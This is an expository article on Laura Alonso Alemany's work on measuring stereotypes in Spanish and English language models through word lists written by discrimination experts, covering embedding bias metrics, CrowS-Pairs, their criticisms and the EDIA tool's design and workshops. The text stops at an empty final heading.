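# Laura Alonso Alemany on participatory bias assessment of language models

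## How stereotypes in language models were measured before 2022

Laura Alonso Alemany is a computational linguist in the computing section of the Faculty of Mathematics, Astronomy, Physics and Computing at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba in Argentina. She also belongs to Fundación Vía Libre, a digital-rights group. A+ Alliance's *Prototype*, a web page about the tool that the university and the foundation built together, describes Vía Libre as a non-profit civil organisation established in Córdoba. Her main collaborators are Beatriz Busaniche of Vía Libre and Luciana Benotti, who belongs to both institutions and to CONICET, Argentina's national research council.

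Alonso Alemany's work on bias addresses who decides what counts as bias in a language model. *Bias assessment for experts in discrimination, not in computer science* (Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues, 2023) defines bias as systematic errors that affect some populations more than others, beyond what chance would produce. To apply this definition, someone must choose which groups to compare and decide which associations are stereotypes, meaning widely shared beliefs that tie a trait or role to a social group.

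Before 2022 computer scientists made most of these choices, usually for English. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers and found that most treated gender as binary and dealt with English or another language rich in data. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar pattern in 273 papers on many kinds of bias. Over 90% dealt with English and nearly half with gender, while four papers dealt with socioeconomic status.

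### Word embeddings and the gender direction

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the contexts in which the word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an embedding has *she* at (1, 2), *he* at (2, 1), *nurse* at (1, 3) and *captain* at (3, 2).

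The usual way to compare two words is cosine similarity, which measures how closely their lists point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For *nurse* and *she* this gives (1×1 + 3×2) / (√10 × √5), or about 0.99. For *nurse* and *he* it gives 0.71. *Captain* scores 0.87 with *she* and 0.99 with *he*. A value of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

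Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, turned this comparison into a measure of bias. They worked mainly with an embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each word as 300 numbers. They pointed out that a difference between the distances from *nurse* to *woman* and from *nurse* to *man* suggests bias. Closeness to *woman* alone proves nothing, since *nurse* is also fairly close to *man*, and all three words refer to humans. Their method has three steps.

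1. Choose words for the two extremes. They took ten pairs whose meanings differ mainly in gender, among them *she–he*, *woman–man*, *daughter–son* and *Mary–John*.
2. Derive a direction. Subtracting one word's list from the other's gives a difference for each pair. The ten differences are not quite parallel, because words have several senses (*man* is also a verb and an exclamation). A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. Call it *g*.
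3. Project other words onto that direction, by computing the cosine similarity between each word and *g*. The sign shows which extreme the word leans towards, and the size shows how far.

With only the pair *she–he*, the direction in the invented embedding is (1, 2) − (2, 1) = (−1, 1). *Nurse* scores 0.45, towards *she*, and *captain* scores −0.20, towards *he*. A word at (1, 1) would score 0.

To sum up a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the sizes of these projections over words that ought to be neutral. They called the result direct bias. With the neutral words numbered from 1 to *n*, it is:

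$$B=\frac{|\cos(w_1,g)|^c+|\cos(w_2,g)|^c+\dots+|\cos(w_n,g)|^c}{n}$$

The exponent *c* sets how strictly the formula measures bias. At *c* = 1 the formula is a plain average, while at *c* = 0 any lean, however small, counts in full. The result for 327 occupation words at *c* = 1 was 0.08.

In the news embedding, the occupations nearest to *she* included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those nearest to *he* included maestro, skipper and philosopher. For each occupation, Bolukbasi and colleagues also asked ten crowd workers whether it was stereotypically female, male or neutral. The workers' ratings and the projections had a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order. The embedding therefore loosely matched the judgements of the workers, who all lived in the United States. *A tool to overcome technical barriers for bias assessment* (Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues,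 2022) later adapted this method to Spanish.

### Masked language models and CrowS-Pairs

An embedding of this kind gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence, whereas a masked language model takes the sentence into account. Its developers train it to fill in hidden words, so it can estimate how probable each candidate is for any gap. BERT is the best-known English example, and BETO is a Spanish one. A simple test for bias is to hide the first word of a sentence that ends "is a programmer" and compare the probabilities of *he* and *she*. Gupta and colleagues trace this use of masked models to work from 2019.

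*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to whole sentences. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models, with 1,508 minimal pairs written by crowd workers in the United States. The two sentences in a minimal pair are identical except for the social group they mention. One expresses or violates a stereotype about a historically disadvantaged American group, and the other replaces that group with an advantaged one. The pairs cover nine types of bias, including race, religion, age and disability.

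To illustrate the scoring, Nangia and colleagues used "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". Comparing the probabilities of the two names would mislead, since *John* may simply be more common in the training text. The method therefore leaves the differing words (*John*, *his*; *Shaniqua*, *her*) in view and scores only the words that both sentences share. It hides *ran*, records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *ran* in that gap, puts the word back, hides *into*, and so on. The score is the sum:

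$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{u_i\in U}\log P(u_i\mid U_{\setminus u_i},M)$$

Here *U* is the set of shared words, *M* is the set of differing words, and *U* without *u<sub>i</sub>* is the set of shared words that remain visible. If the sums were −9 for the John sentence and −11 for the Shaniqua sentence (invented figures), the model would favour the John sentence. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence gets the higher sum, regardless of the size of the difference.

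Nangia and colleagues treated 50% as the ideal score. BERT scored 60.5%, and two other masked models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1% and 67.0%. Nangia and colleagues warned that the stereotypes were specific to the United States and that a low score would not show that a model was free of bias. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, adds that short, isolated sentences cannot capture bias that depends on a longer context.

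### Criticisms of the measures

By the time the Córdoba team began publishing on bias, other researchers had found serious faults in these methods. One is that projections and sentence scores measure associations inside a model, which may not predict how an application that uses the model will treat people, such as job seekers. Alonso Alemany and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which measured bias fell but bias in applications did not, and work from 2019 in which crude corrections to embeddings made applications less fair.

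Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in embeddings correlates with bias in the applications built on them. They trained embeddings in English and Spanish and scored each with WEAT, a widely used measure that compares average cosine similarities between word lists. On these embeddings they built hate speech detectors in both languages and, in English only, a system that identifies which person a pronoun refers to. They then raised or lowered the bias of each embedding and measured the bias of the embeddings and applications again. The two correlated fairly closely in a handful of conditions, but in most there was no correlation or a negative one.

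Katô and Miyao (2024) later qualified this result in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. They objected that the metrics being compared had often measured different things, such as school subjects in the word list and jobs in the application test. They drew their word lists from the application's own test data instead, and found moderate to high correlations for some applications and little or none for others.

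Evidence on large language models is mixed too. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applied the same measures to pre-trained models and to the tasks built on them, and reported that biases can carry over from the models to the tasks. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) retrained three models so that "women" and "men" became about equally probable answers to questions such as who often struggles to repay a loan. The models' decisions on credit, employment and income data then became fairer in most settings.

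Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found a different pattern when testing eight recent models with Chilean surnames. When asked to distribute 100 points across levels of school and university prestige, seven of the eight models gave clearly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The gap was 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored invented applicants whose files were identical except for the name. The effect of an elite surname was close enough to zero to count as negligible in five models, including Gemini, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames.

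These findings can both be true. Arzaghi and colleagues altered a model and then examined its behavior, while Abdullah X tested whether models with stronger associations also make more biased decisions. Eight models are too few to settle the second question. Still, an association score is not a safe basis for judging an application's fairness, so the original criticism stands on that point.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined what CrowS-Pairs and three similar benchmarks were supposed to measure, and whether their sentences measured it. The title comes from one of the other three, where a test for racial stereotypes opens with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon. One CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a Scottish horse with an American one, although the contrast involves no power relation between the two countries. In another, Vince is either poor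 or rich "so he had very little money", and a model that favours *poor* is only following the logic of the sentence. Blodgett and colleagues also found no clear argument for why 50% should mean "unbiased".

Four members of Blodgett's team labelled a sample from each collection and estimated the share of tests free of all the faults they had listed. The share ranged from 0% to 58%, and was 3% for CrowS-Pairs. Ignoring basic slips, such as typing errors and clumsy edits, raises the CrowS-Pairs figure only to 7%. Yet when Nangia and colleagues had earlier asked a new group of crowd workers to judge 100 of the pairs, the workers accepted 80%. The two groups applied different criteria, so the percentages do not contradict each other, but they show how much the result depends on who judges the tests. Blodgett and colleagues suggested involving experts, including people who have been harmed by stereotyping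 language.

Later reviews support the complaint. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) notes that there is no standard for what evidence a bias measure needs to be trusted. Abdullah X cites a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined and scored the abstract qualities they were meant to test.

The criticism that mattered most to the Córdoba team concerns the word lists. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers and found that researchers often did not explain their choices. In seven of the papers, researchers had reused lists from earlier studies. Some lists contained the prejudice they were supposed to detect. One for "ugliness" included *fat* and *wrinkled*, and one for "domestic work" included *mom*.

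Antoniak and Mimno then showed that the choice of word list changes the result. They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They took several published word lists that stand for "female" and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words in embeddings trained on reviews. The lists agreed for romance novels but diverged widely for history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list was used. The pairing of the words also matters. With the original pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, one direction stood out clearly, but when Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the same words into new pairs, no single direction dominated. For words about social class, shuffled pairs gave a stronger direction than the intended ones.

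They concluded that word lists are probably unavoidable and that researchers have to choose, test and document them carefully. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), an independent reproduction, obtained most of the same results.

Translating word lists adds another difficulty, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found when they needed lists in Spanish. The existing lists were literal translations from English and kept names such as *Amy*, which is rare in Spanish-speaking communities and sounds upper-class there. Grammar was a worse problem. The nouns for science (*ciencia*, *geometría*) and the arts (*escultura*, *novela*) were almost all feminine, and embeddings place words of the same grammatical gender closer together. A test of whether science is associated with men and art with women therefore partly measures Spanish grammar. The researchers had to rewrite the lists substantially before using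 them.

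## The 2022 proposal: discrimination experts should define bias

If the result of a bias test depends on the word list, it matters who writes the list. The Córdoba team wanted the writer to be a discrimination expert, meaning a person who knows a form of discrimination through study, work or experience, whatever their technical training. The team first made this case in July 2022, in *A tool to overcome technical barriers for bias assessment*, and revised and retitled the paper in March 2023. Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues (2022), in *A methodology to characterize bias and harmful stereotypes in natural language processing*, as the revision is called, reason roughly as follows:

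1. Bias in a language model is the visible trace of social, cultural and economic causes, which most computer scientists working on bias lack the training to analyse.
2. A good description, in words, of how discrimination appears in language improves a bias test more than a refinement of the metric does.
3. The people who could write that description cannot use most of the existing tools, which require programming or a knowledge of machine learning.
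4. In Latin America, interdisciplinary teams and training that could make up for this are usually not available.

They conclude that discrimination experts need tools they can use on their own, and that firms and institutions should involve these experts well before releasing a product.

### Bias as a social problem

"Our society is racist, so the real data contain racism," Alonso Alemany said in Spanish to La Voz, a Córdoba newspaper. She said that systems that look for patterns in those data find racist ones, and that the same holds for sexism and discrimination against people with disabilities. One example in the article is an Amazon program that sorted job applications. It had learned to treat women as poor candidates because the company had hired hardly any.

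Companies often defend their models by arguing that they only reproduce tendencies in the data. Alonso Alemany rejects this defence in her chapter of *¿Aprendizaje automágico?*, a popular introduction to machine learning by Ferrante, Alonso Alemany and colleagues (2022), because people choose the data, the way to represent them and the algorithm. The language models behind machine translation reproduce stereotypes about gender and ethnicity but not sexually explicit language, because their developers kept such language out of the training data. Benotti made the same comparison in La Voz. Companies could remove bias from training data by hand, as they already do with pornography, but this is expensive and the large technology companies do not prioritise it. On this view, developers are responsible for leaving society's prejudices in their models.

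The chapter also argues for bringing in outsiders, because standard fairness metrics work only after someone has identified the group at risk. These metrics compare a system's results for people with a protected attribute, such as a given gender or ethnicity, with its results for everyone else. Alonso Alemany's example is a speech recogniser that works poorly for some speakers. Those speakers may come from a certain region or social group, have high or low voices, or have a neurological or motor condition, and the developers may never have thought of them as a group. Besides having commands fail, they may come to see their own variety of Spanish as backward, or themselves as inept.

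Alonso Alemany argues that people cannot see their own biases, so a system will almost inevitably contain those of its designers. The best remedy she knows is to include more points of view in the design instead of trying to eliminate bias. This is a good reason to involve people from outside computer science, but a weaker one to rely on any single expert, because someone who knows racism well may overlook discrimination against disabled people as easily as a programmer would.

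### Words before metrics

The team kept the basic method of Bolukbasi and colleagues but let users focus on the words rather than the mathematics. A user first defines a bias space, a scale between two opposed ideas such as young and old, by writing a word list for each end. The user then chooses words of interest and sees where they fall on the scale. The software still computes cosine similarities, but Alonso Alemany and colleagues wanted to hide terms like "vector" and "cosine" from users and speak instead of words, their contexts and how similar they are.

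Some researchers argue instead that an algorithm should choose the words because the choice is subjective. The Córdoba team objects that automation adds technical complexity, which keeps out the people who understand the causes of the bias. The team also prefers to correct bias in the training texts rather than in a finished embedding, citing work from 2019 in which this was more effective. Deciding which texts to edit or replace also requires someone who knows the subject.

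The revised paper does not make clear how far the team wanted to move away from metrics. Its abstract proposes qualitative exploration "in addition to" a metric-based approach, while its introduction proposes it "instead of" one, and the plans for future work include a wider set of metrics. Using both is easier to defend, because exploration can find associations that nobody was looking for, but comparing two models or checking whether a correction has worked requires some form of measurement.

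The 2022 proposal also does not test whether discrimination experts choose better words than computer scientists do. Antoniak and Mimno had shown that different word lists can lead to different conclusions, so the choice of words is important, but their finding does not establish which group chooses better. Testing this would require collecting lists from both groups and comparing how well they predict the errors of a real application.

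### Sixteen words in English and Spanish

The team's own evidence on word lists comes from comparing English and Spanish. The English bias space had *woman, girl, she, mother, daughter* and *feminine* at one end and *man, boy, he, father, son* and *masculine* at the other. The team translated both lists and the 16 words of interest into Spanish. Eight of the 16 words leaned towards the feminine end in English, but only five did in Spanish, where *nurse*, *care* and *wash* leaned towards the masculine end.

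The change is easiest to explain for *nurse*. English has one word for nurses of any gender, whereas Spanish has *enfermera* for a woman and *enfermero* for a man. The translated list used *enfermero*, so that word's position reflects its gender as well as any stereotype about nurses. Alonso Alemany and colleagues do not explain the changes for *care* and *wash*. One possible cause is that each can be a noun or a verb in English, while Spanish has separate words, such as *cuidado* and *cuidar*. Translating with only one of them leaves out some of the contexts that shaped the English result.

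The two embeddings also came from different texts, the English one being the news embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. Even with a perfect translation, a word could therefore change sides because the texts covered different subjects or came from different cultures. The comparison gives good reason not to assume that an English test will work in Spanish, but it cannot show how much of the change came from translation. A cleaner test would use a single Spanish embedding and compare translated word lists with lists written for Spanish.

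Grammatical gender, which had already forced Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues to rewrite their lists, is a problem with any set of texts. Spanish nouns for people usually match the person's gender, but the gender of nouns for things is purely grammatical. *Mesa* (table) is feminine, although people don't associate tables with women. Articles and adjectives take the gender of the noun they accompany, as in *la mesa blanca* ("the white table"), so these neighbouring words carry the grammatical pattern into the embedding.

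Other researchers had proposed a mathematical solution in 2019, which gives grammatical gender a dimension of its own, separate from the one for the gender of people. Alonso Alemany and colleagues considered this too hard to follow for people without technical training. They changed the words instead, in three ways:

- **The ends of the scale.** Pronouns alone cannot define masculine and feminine in Spanish, because they are less frequent than in English and do not serve the same functions. *Trabaja*, for example, can mean either "he works" or "she works" with no pronoun at all. The lists therefore need other words, chosen for Spanish.
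- **Neutral words of interest.** The team looked for words that do not vary with a person's gender: verbs, adverbs, abstract nouns, collective nouns, and adjectives with a single ending for both genders.
- **Paired forms.** Neutral words are too few to cover the language, so the team also placed both forms of a word on the scale and compared how far each lay towards its own end.

With paired forms, the evidence of bias is a difference in how far the two forms lean. A feminine lean in *enfermera* (female nurse) is not enough by itself, since the word ought to lean feminine. But if *enfermera* scored 0.30 towards the feminine end and *enfermero* (male nurse) scored 0.10 towards the masculine end (invented figures), the difference of 0.20 would suggest that the texts associate nursing with women. The team did find that *enfermera* was much more strongly feminine than *enfermero* was masculine,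 while *mujer* (woman) and *hombre* (man) lay about equally far from the middle.

The method needs no new mathematics, and a Spanish speaker can follow it without training. But it does not remove every effect of grammar. Spanish also uses masculine forms for mixed groups, so texts with *enfermeros* may be about women as well as men, which could weaken the masculine lean. A rare word can also appear strongly associated with another by chance, as the team warns. A user therefore needs to know how often each form occurs, and in what kind of sentence, before treating the difference as a stereotype.

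### Technical barriers and the Latin American case

Alonso Alemany and colleagues reviewed the tools then available to show that they kept discrimination experts out. Several were libraries for Python programmers. Others had a graphical interface but still required technical knowledge. For instance, users of the What-If Tool had to choose between statistical measures known by abbreviations such as AUC. WordBias was simpler and let users write their own lists, but as of October 2022 it worked with only one embedding. The team complained that social scientists had mostly been left to label data for other people's systems.

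In *Now that you are concerned about AI, what can you do*, a later talk for the Goethe-Institut, Alonso Alemany argued that people can judge a system by its behaviour without understanding its inner workings. Her example was Twitter's automatic cropping of large photos. Users with no particular knowledge of AI uploaded test images and found that the crops favoured white, smiling faces. Twitter later removed the feature. The example supports her point for products whose results everyone can see. A word embedding is harder to check this way because it is a component inside other software, so outsiders can examine its behaviour only if someone builds them a tool.

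The team considered this need especially pressing in Latin America. A discrimination expert in a public office with no data scientist and no training budget must be able to carry out the analysis alone. The team says the region has this shortage but gives no figures for it. Their other regional argument has more support. The English-language research that dominated the field came mostly from large, well-funded laboratories in the northern hemisphere. Biases about nationality, power and social status, which the team says deeply affect the global South, received less attention. Even a model made for Spanish may not fill this gap. Benotti told La Voz that the data for such models come mainly from Spain, where only a minority of Spanish speakers live.

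### Two trials with users

Before building its own tool, the team tried an existing one with two groups. It adapted Responsibly, a Python toolkit that implements the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. It gave both groups a tutorial notebook, which combined explanations with runnable code. Both groups explored an embedding with a 100,000-word vocabulary, trained on a large collection of Spanish text.

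The first group were junior data scientists near the end of a year-long course, most of whom had come from fields other than computer science. They saw a demonstration on gender bias during a short course on ethics and then explored another bias at home in teams. The teams chose rich and poor, Latin American and North American, and old and young. One team found that words with negative meanings tended to lie closer to "poor" and words with positive meanings closer to "rich". The students reported no major difficulties and were satisfied with their findings. They also applied the toolkit's corrections for bias, but did not analyse their effect. Alonso Alemany and colleagues called the work "satisfactory but rather uncritical", and blamed their own presentation of the method, not the students.

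The second group, made up of journalists, linguists and social scientists, used the toolkit in a twelve-hour workshop. The organisers encouraged criticism, asked participants to frame their explorations as hypotheses, and watched them work. Some participants examined verbs on a scale from young to old and found *sleep* closer to "old". They did not accept this as a finding and wanted to read the sentences in which *sleep* appeared with words for old age. They noticed that some of those words had both positive and negative senses, and added that old age may bring respect in one culture and disregard in another. One participant said, "I feel like I am torturing the data".

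The group asked to see how often each word occurred and in which sentences, to get suggestions for similar words, and to compare embeddings from different periods, places and kinds of text. These requests shaped the team's next tool, EDIA. They also show a weakness in the method, since its intended users judged that positions on a scale were not enough to support a conclusion.

The trials cannot show that social scientists are more critical than data scientists, because the two groups worked under different conditions. The data scientists had a course assignment to complete at home, while the social scientists had a long workshop whose leaders asked for objections. Either difference could account for the results. The team also kept no systematic record. The data scientists did not have to report how they had explored their chosen bias, the social scientists wrote no formal report, and the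 team does not give the number of participants in either group. The paper lists the data scientists' training as 350 hours in one place and 180 in another.

Alonso Alemany and colleagues conclude that reducing technical complexity encourages experts to engage. In the trials, people without technical skills could understand word lists and use them to form hypotheses after a brief introduction. However, the trials had no comparison group using a more technical tool, so they can't show how much the simplification helped.

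### Checks before release, and the role of law

The team wants firms and institutions to include discrimination experts permanently in their development teams and to check language technology for bias before releasing it. In her Goethe-Institut talk, Alonso Alemany illustrated the danger of finding errors too late with a Dutch system that estimated the risk of childcare benefit fraud. It wrongly flagged many families, disproportionately those with dual nationality or low incomes. The tax authorities demanded large repayments, which pushed families into poverty. Some people killed themselves, and more than 1,000 children went into foster care.

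The July 2022 version of the paper also said that governments should apply existing human-rights law to these systems instead of passing new laws specific to AI. The March 2023 revision omits this passage but keeps the call for early checks. It still presents audits as a way to protect fundamental rights, such as education and freedom from discrimination.

Alonso Alemany's own chapter, also from 2022, is more favourable to new rules. She agrees that existing laws guarantee the right not to suffer discrimination, but finds them hard to apply to specific, often subtle cases involving complex technology. She therefore welcomes rules that assign responsibility, set up controls and give users a way to complain, as rules for food and medicines already do. She is most hopeful about laws that require systems to be auditable wherever fundamental rights are at stake, and cites Spain's 2021 "rider law",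 which protects delivery workers on digital platforms. She thinks such requirements are technically feasible because metrics for monitoring a system and methods for explaining its predictions already exist.

The joint paper and the chapter agree on which right should be protected but differ on whether general law can protect it. The chapter's position is stronger on one practical point, which Alonso Alemany had raised earlier with La Voz. She said that people can ask for an explanation when another person discriminates against them, but may not know where to complain when a machine does. A general right to equal treatment does not by itself specify which company or office has to answer.

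## EDIA in 2023: how the tool works and what its users found

Alonso Alemany's team built EDIA partly because the social scientists who tried an adapted toolkit in 2022 had asked to see the texts behind the numbers. The name stands for *Estereotipos y Discriminación en Inteligencia Artificial*, or Stereotypes and Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence. They presented it in May 2023 at a workshop on cross-cultural language technology in Dubrovnik. EDIA runs in a web browser and requires no coding. By default it examines one Spanish word embedding and BETO, a Spanish masked language model.

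### The four functions

EDIA has four tabs, and users can switch between them. The March 2023 revision by Alonso Alemany and colleagues describes each tab in detail.

In the Data tab, users look up a word in the text used to train the embedding. A graph shows how often every word in the vocabulary occurs, with an orange line marking the chosen word. If the line is far to the left, the word is rare and its position in the embedding is less reliable. The tab also shows how the word's occurrences divide among the 15 collections that make up the text. On request, it displays a random sample of sentences containing the word, five by default. The software only counts and searches, but it saves users from handling an enormous collection of text themselves.

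The Explore Words tab draws lists of words on a flat map, with a colour for each list. Words that occur in similar contexts appear close together. Users can also add each word's nearest neighbours, which may reveal a sense they had not thought of or supply more words for a list. The map uses principal component analysis to reduce the hundreds of numbers for each word to two, which cannot preserve all the original distances. Words that differ mainly in a discarded direction therefore also appear close together. Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021) rejected this kind of map for their own bias tool, WordBias, because the lost information could make a word look more or less biased than it is. EDIA's map is useful for collecting words but a poor basis for concluding that two words are associated.

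The Biases in Words tab places words of interest in a bias space. If the user enters two word lists, the tab shows a bar chart in which longer, darker bars mean a stronger lean towards one list. With four lists, it plots the words on two axes. In the team's example, with man–woman and old–young axes, *pelear* (to fight) falls towards man and old, and *maquillar* (to put on make-up) towards woman and young. EDIA uses the cosine-based measure of Bolukbasi and colleagues but doesn't show the user any vectors or formulas.

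A word's position on the plane combines two separate scores, so it may not show a stereotype that applies only to a combination of groups. Ghai and colleagues give the example of hair weaves, which people associate with Black women but not strongly with Black people or women in general.

Workshop participants found other words and biases that the scales could not handle. *Rico* can mean wealthy or tasty, or be part of the names Puerto Rico and Costa Rica, but an embedding represents all these uses with one list of numbers. Some biases involve more than two groups, and others involve a group with no obvious opposite. For example, participants had no word to put at the other end of the scale from "indigenous".

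The Biases in Sentences tab avoids some of these problems by supplying context. The user writes a sentence with a blank and a list of words to fill it, and EDIA ranks the completed sentences using BETO's probabilities. The calculation follows CrowS-Pairs, which scores the words that the sentences share. If the user enters no words, EDIA suggests the five most probable words according to BETO. Users can exclude unwanted words, as well as articles, prepositions and conjunctions.

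In Spanish, however, changing only the word in the blank can make a sentence ungrammatical. In "El … es perezoso" ("The … is lazy"), *hombre* (man) fits, but *mujer* (woman) would require *La* and *perezosa*. A low score for *mujer* could therefore reflect the grammatical error instead of a stereotype. Users need to write sentences in which no other word has to agree with the missing one.

Comparing two complete sentences would also solve this, because the user could correct the grammar of each. The code in Via Libre's *edia_full_en*, the English version of the tool, includes a separate CrowS-Pairs interface. The EDIA project's landing page illustrates such a comparison with one sentence saying that homosexual couples should not be allowed to marry and another saying the same of heterosexual couples.

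Alonso Alemany and colleagues interpret equal scores as no bias regarding the stereotypes in the sentences, and unequal scores as some kind of bias. Two different words will hardly ever score exactly the same, and the researchers set no threshold, so users must decide how large a difference matters.

### Marilina and Tomás

The team explains how to use EDIA through a story about two invented people. The team based the story on its experience with data scientists and discrimination experts, and workshop participants reviewed it. The original was set in Argentina, but the published version is set in the United States so that readers who do not know Spanish can follow it more easily.

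Marilina is a data scientist who is building software to send citizens' requests to the right government department. The software compares each new request with ones that people have already classified and gives it the label of the most similar one. She measures similarity with a ready-made word embedding, which improves the results on her test data.

Marilina is descended from Latin American immigrants and checks how the software treats requests from that group. She finds that it sometimes sends their applications for small-business grants to the immigration department. These applications take longer, a few get lost, and some applicants give up. Hairdressers and bakeries are among the businesses with the most errors.

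She traces the errors to the embedding. In EDIA, she defines a scale with "Latin American" at one end and "North American" at the other. *Hairdresser* and *bakery* fall towards "Latin American", as she suspected, but the words at the other end do not match her intuitions, so she asks the non-discrimination office for help.

The office sends Tomás, a social worker. He recognises the delays and wrongful refusals as forms of discrimination that his office tries to prevent, and adds that the mistakes may make applicants feel less deserving. He is lost when Marilina describes the embedding as a projection into a space with fewer dimensions. He understands it once she says that it summarises the contexts in which words occur. He then works through the tabs as follows:

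1. He looks up "Latin American" in the Data tab. The training text consists of newspaper articles, and most of those that mention Latin Americans report disasters and other troubles or show people in stereotyped roles, such as farm hands and waiters.
2. He decides that one word is not enough to define each end of the scale. With the Explore Words tab he finds others, including *latino* and the names of Latin American nationalities.
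3. He checks his words of interest in context. He drops *shop*, which often turns out to be short for Photoshop, and *capoeira trainer*, which is very rare.
4. He adjusts the lists until the positions of the words match the software's errors. Hairdressers, bakers and dressmakers lean towards "Latin American", and their applications are the ones that most often go astray.
5. He writes sentences that express the same bias, partly borrowed from a benchmark in English and French, for testing language models later.

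Tomás reports his findings and suggests editing the training text so that the hairdressers, designers and bakers it mentions have a more balanced mix of nationalities. Marilina can also use his lists to look for a less biased embedding.

The story explains the procedure well, but an invented case is not evidence that the procedure works. It is also inconsistent, describing the embedding first as trained on Wikipedia and later as trained on newspapers. More importantly, Marilina and Tomás never test their diagnosis, which would require replacing or retraining the embedding and checking whether the grant applications then reached the right department.

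Tomás also depends heavily on Marilina. She finds the errors, traces them to the embedding and installs a local copy of EDIA so that he can examine the embedding she is using. According to the 2022 proposal, experts in Latin America must be able to work without an interdisciplinary team. EDIA lets them do this with the models in its public version, but someone with technical skills still has to connect EDIA to the model in a real product.

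### The workshops

The team used four hands-on workshops to help develop EDIA, two before it had a graphical interface and two after. Alonso Alemany and colleagues describe the format as a three-hour session held in person and in Spanish. The participants were unpaid volunteers who completed surveys before and after the session about their expertise, their experience with the tool and the features they wanted.

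Participants worked on forms of discrimination they knew. Some explored bias about age, body size, disability and poverty, and stereotypes about people from different Argentine provinces. Others looked at gender violence, young people or psychological traits. Most of the experts specialised in gender discrimination, so other kinds received less attention.

The May 2023 paper describes only one specific finding. Participants in one workshop compared words about female and male sexuality, which some other tools might have censored. The Spanish language model associated the words about female sexuality with disease and those about male sexuality with health.

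A borrowed list of occupations would never reveal this kind of association. But the paper does not give the words, scores or sentences behind it, so the finding is hard to interpret. The training text may discuss women's sexuality mainly in connection with illness, which would be a real bias in the data. Or participants may have chosen more clinical words for women than for men. The two word lists and sentences from the training text would help tell these explanations apart.

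The paper gives two different accounts of workshop attendance. Its discussion section reports four workshops "involving 70 and 30 experts", which probably means 70 people in the first two and 30 in the last two, or 100 in total. Its limitations section mentions three workshops with 50 people each, which would make 150.

The paper refers to the March 2023 revision for more detail, but that revision covers only the two trials of the adapted toolkit and gives no attendance figures. One trial was a twelve-hour workshop, which does not fit the three-hour format either. The paper says the team "designed" three workshops of 50, so 50 may have been the planned size, but this is a guess.

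The missing survey results are a bigger problem than the attendance figures. Alonso Alemany and colleagues report that participants were satisfied and "successfully modeled different biases", but they do not give the survey answers or define success. It is therefore unclear how many people could use EDIA unaided, or whether two experts on the same form of discrimination would reach similar conclusions. The team also held sessions for the general public and says these participants could explore biases intuitively.

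### Revising lists until they seem right

EDIA users write word lists, see where the words of interest fall, then change the lists and look again until they consider the lists a good representation of the bias. The danger is that they will stop when the result matches what they already believed.

For example, suppose a word with no real connection to age leans clearly towards "old" with one list in five, just because of the words on that list. Someone who tries five unrelated lists has about a 67% chance of seeing the lean at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Real revisions share many words, so the chance would usually be lower. If the user reports only the final list, readers cannot tell how many lists came before it.

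Looking at contexts is a partial safeguard because it gives users a reason, independent of the result, to change a list. When Tomás sees that *shop* often means Photoshop, he can reject it wherever it falls on his scale. His deletion of *capoeira trainer* is less sound. He drops it partly because it is rare, which is a good reason, but also because its position does not match his intuition, and an unexpected position may be a discovery.

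Reusing the lists unchanged on another model is a stronger check. If lists developed on one embedding show the same pattern in a second, the user can't have adjusted them to fit the second. Two embeddings trained on similar texts may still share the same quirks, so the best check would use an embedding trained on a different kind of text. The May 2023 paper limits reuse of the sentence lists to other masked language models, although Tomás hopes to test a chatbot with his.

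Reusing lists can also mislead people who are choosing between models. Tomás adjusted his lists until they showed the bias clearly in Marilina's embedding. A replacement embedding might then score better because he had not fitted the lists to it. For a fair comparison, he could develop the lists on a third embedding or finalize them before seeing any scores.

The story does contain one external check, in which Tomás compares the words' positions with the software's actual errors, but he knew about those errors when he chose the words. He could develop his lists with half of the misrouted applications and see whether the lists predict the errors in the other half.

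The same problem affects other tools. Ghai and colleagues state that there is no objective way to choose word lists, and advise users with several candidates to pick the one that best fits their knowledge of the subject. This is reasonable for exploration, where the aim is to find possible biases for further study. The problem is more serious when the lists are used as evidence that one model is more biased than another. Users should then record the lists they discarded, so that others can check whether the conclusion depends on the final choice.

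### Limits the team acknowledges

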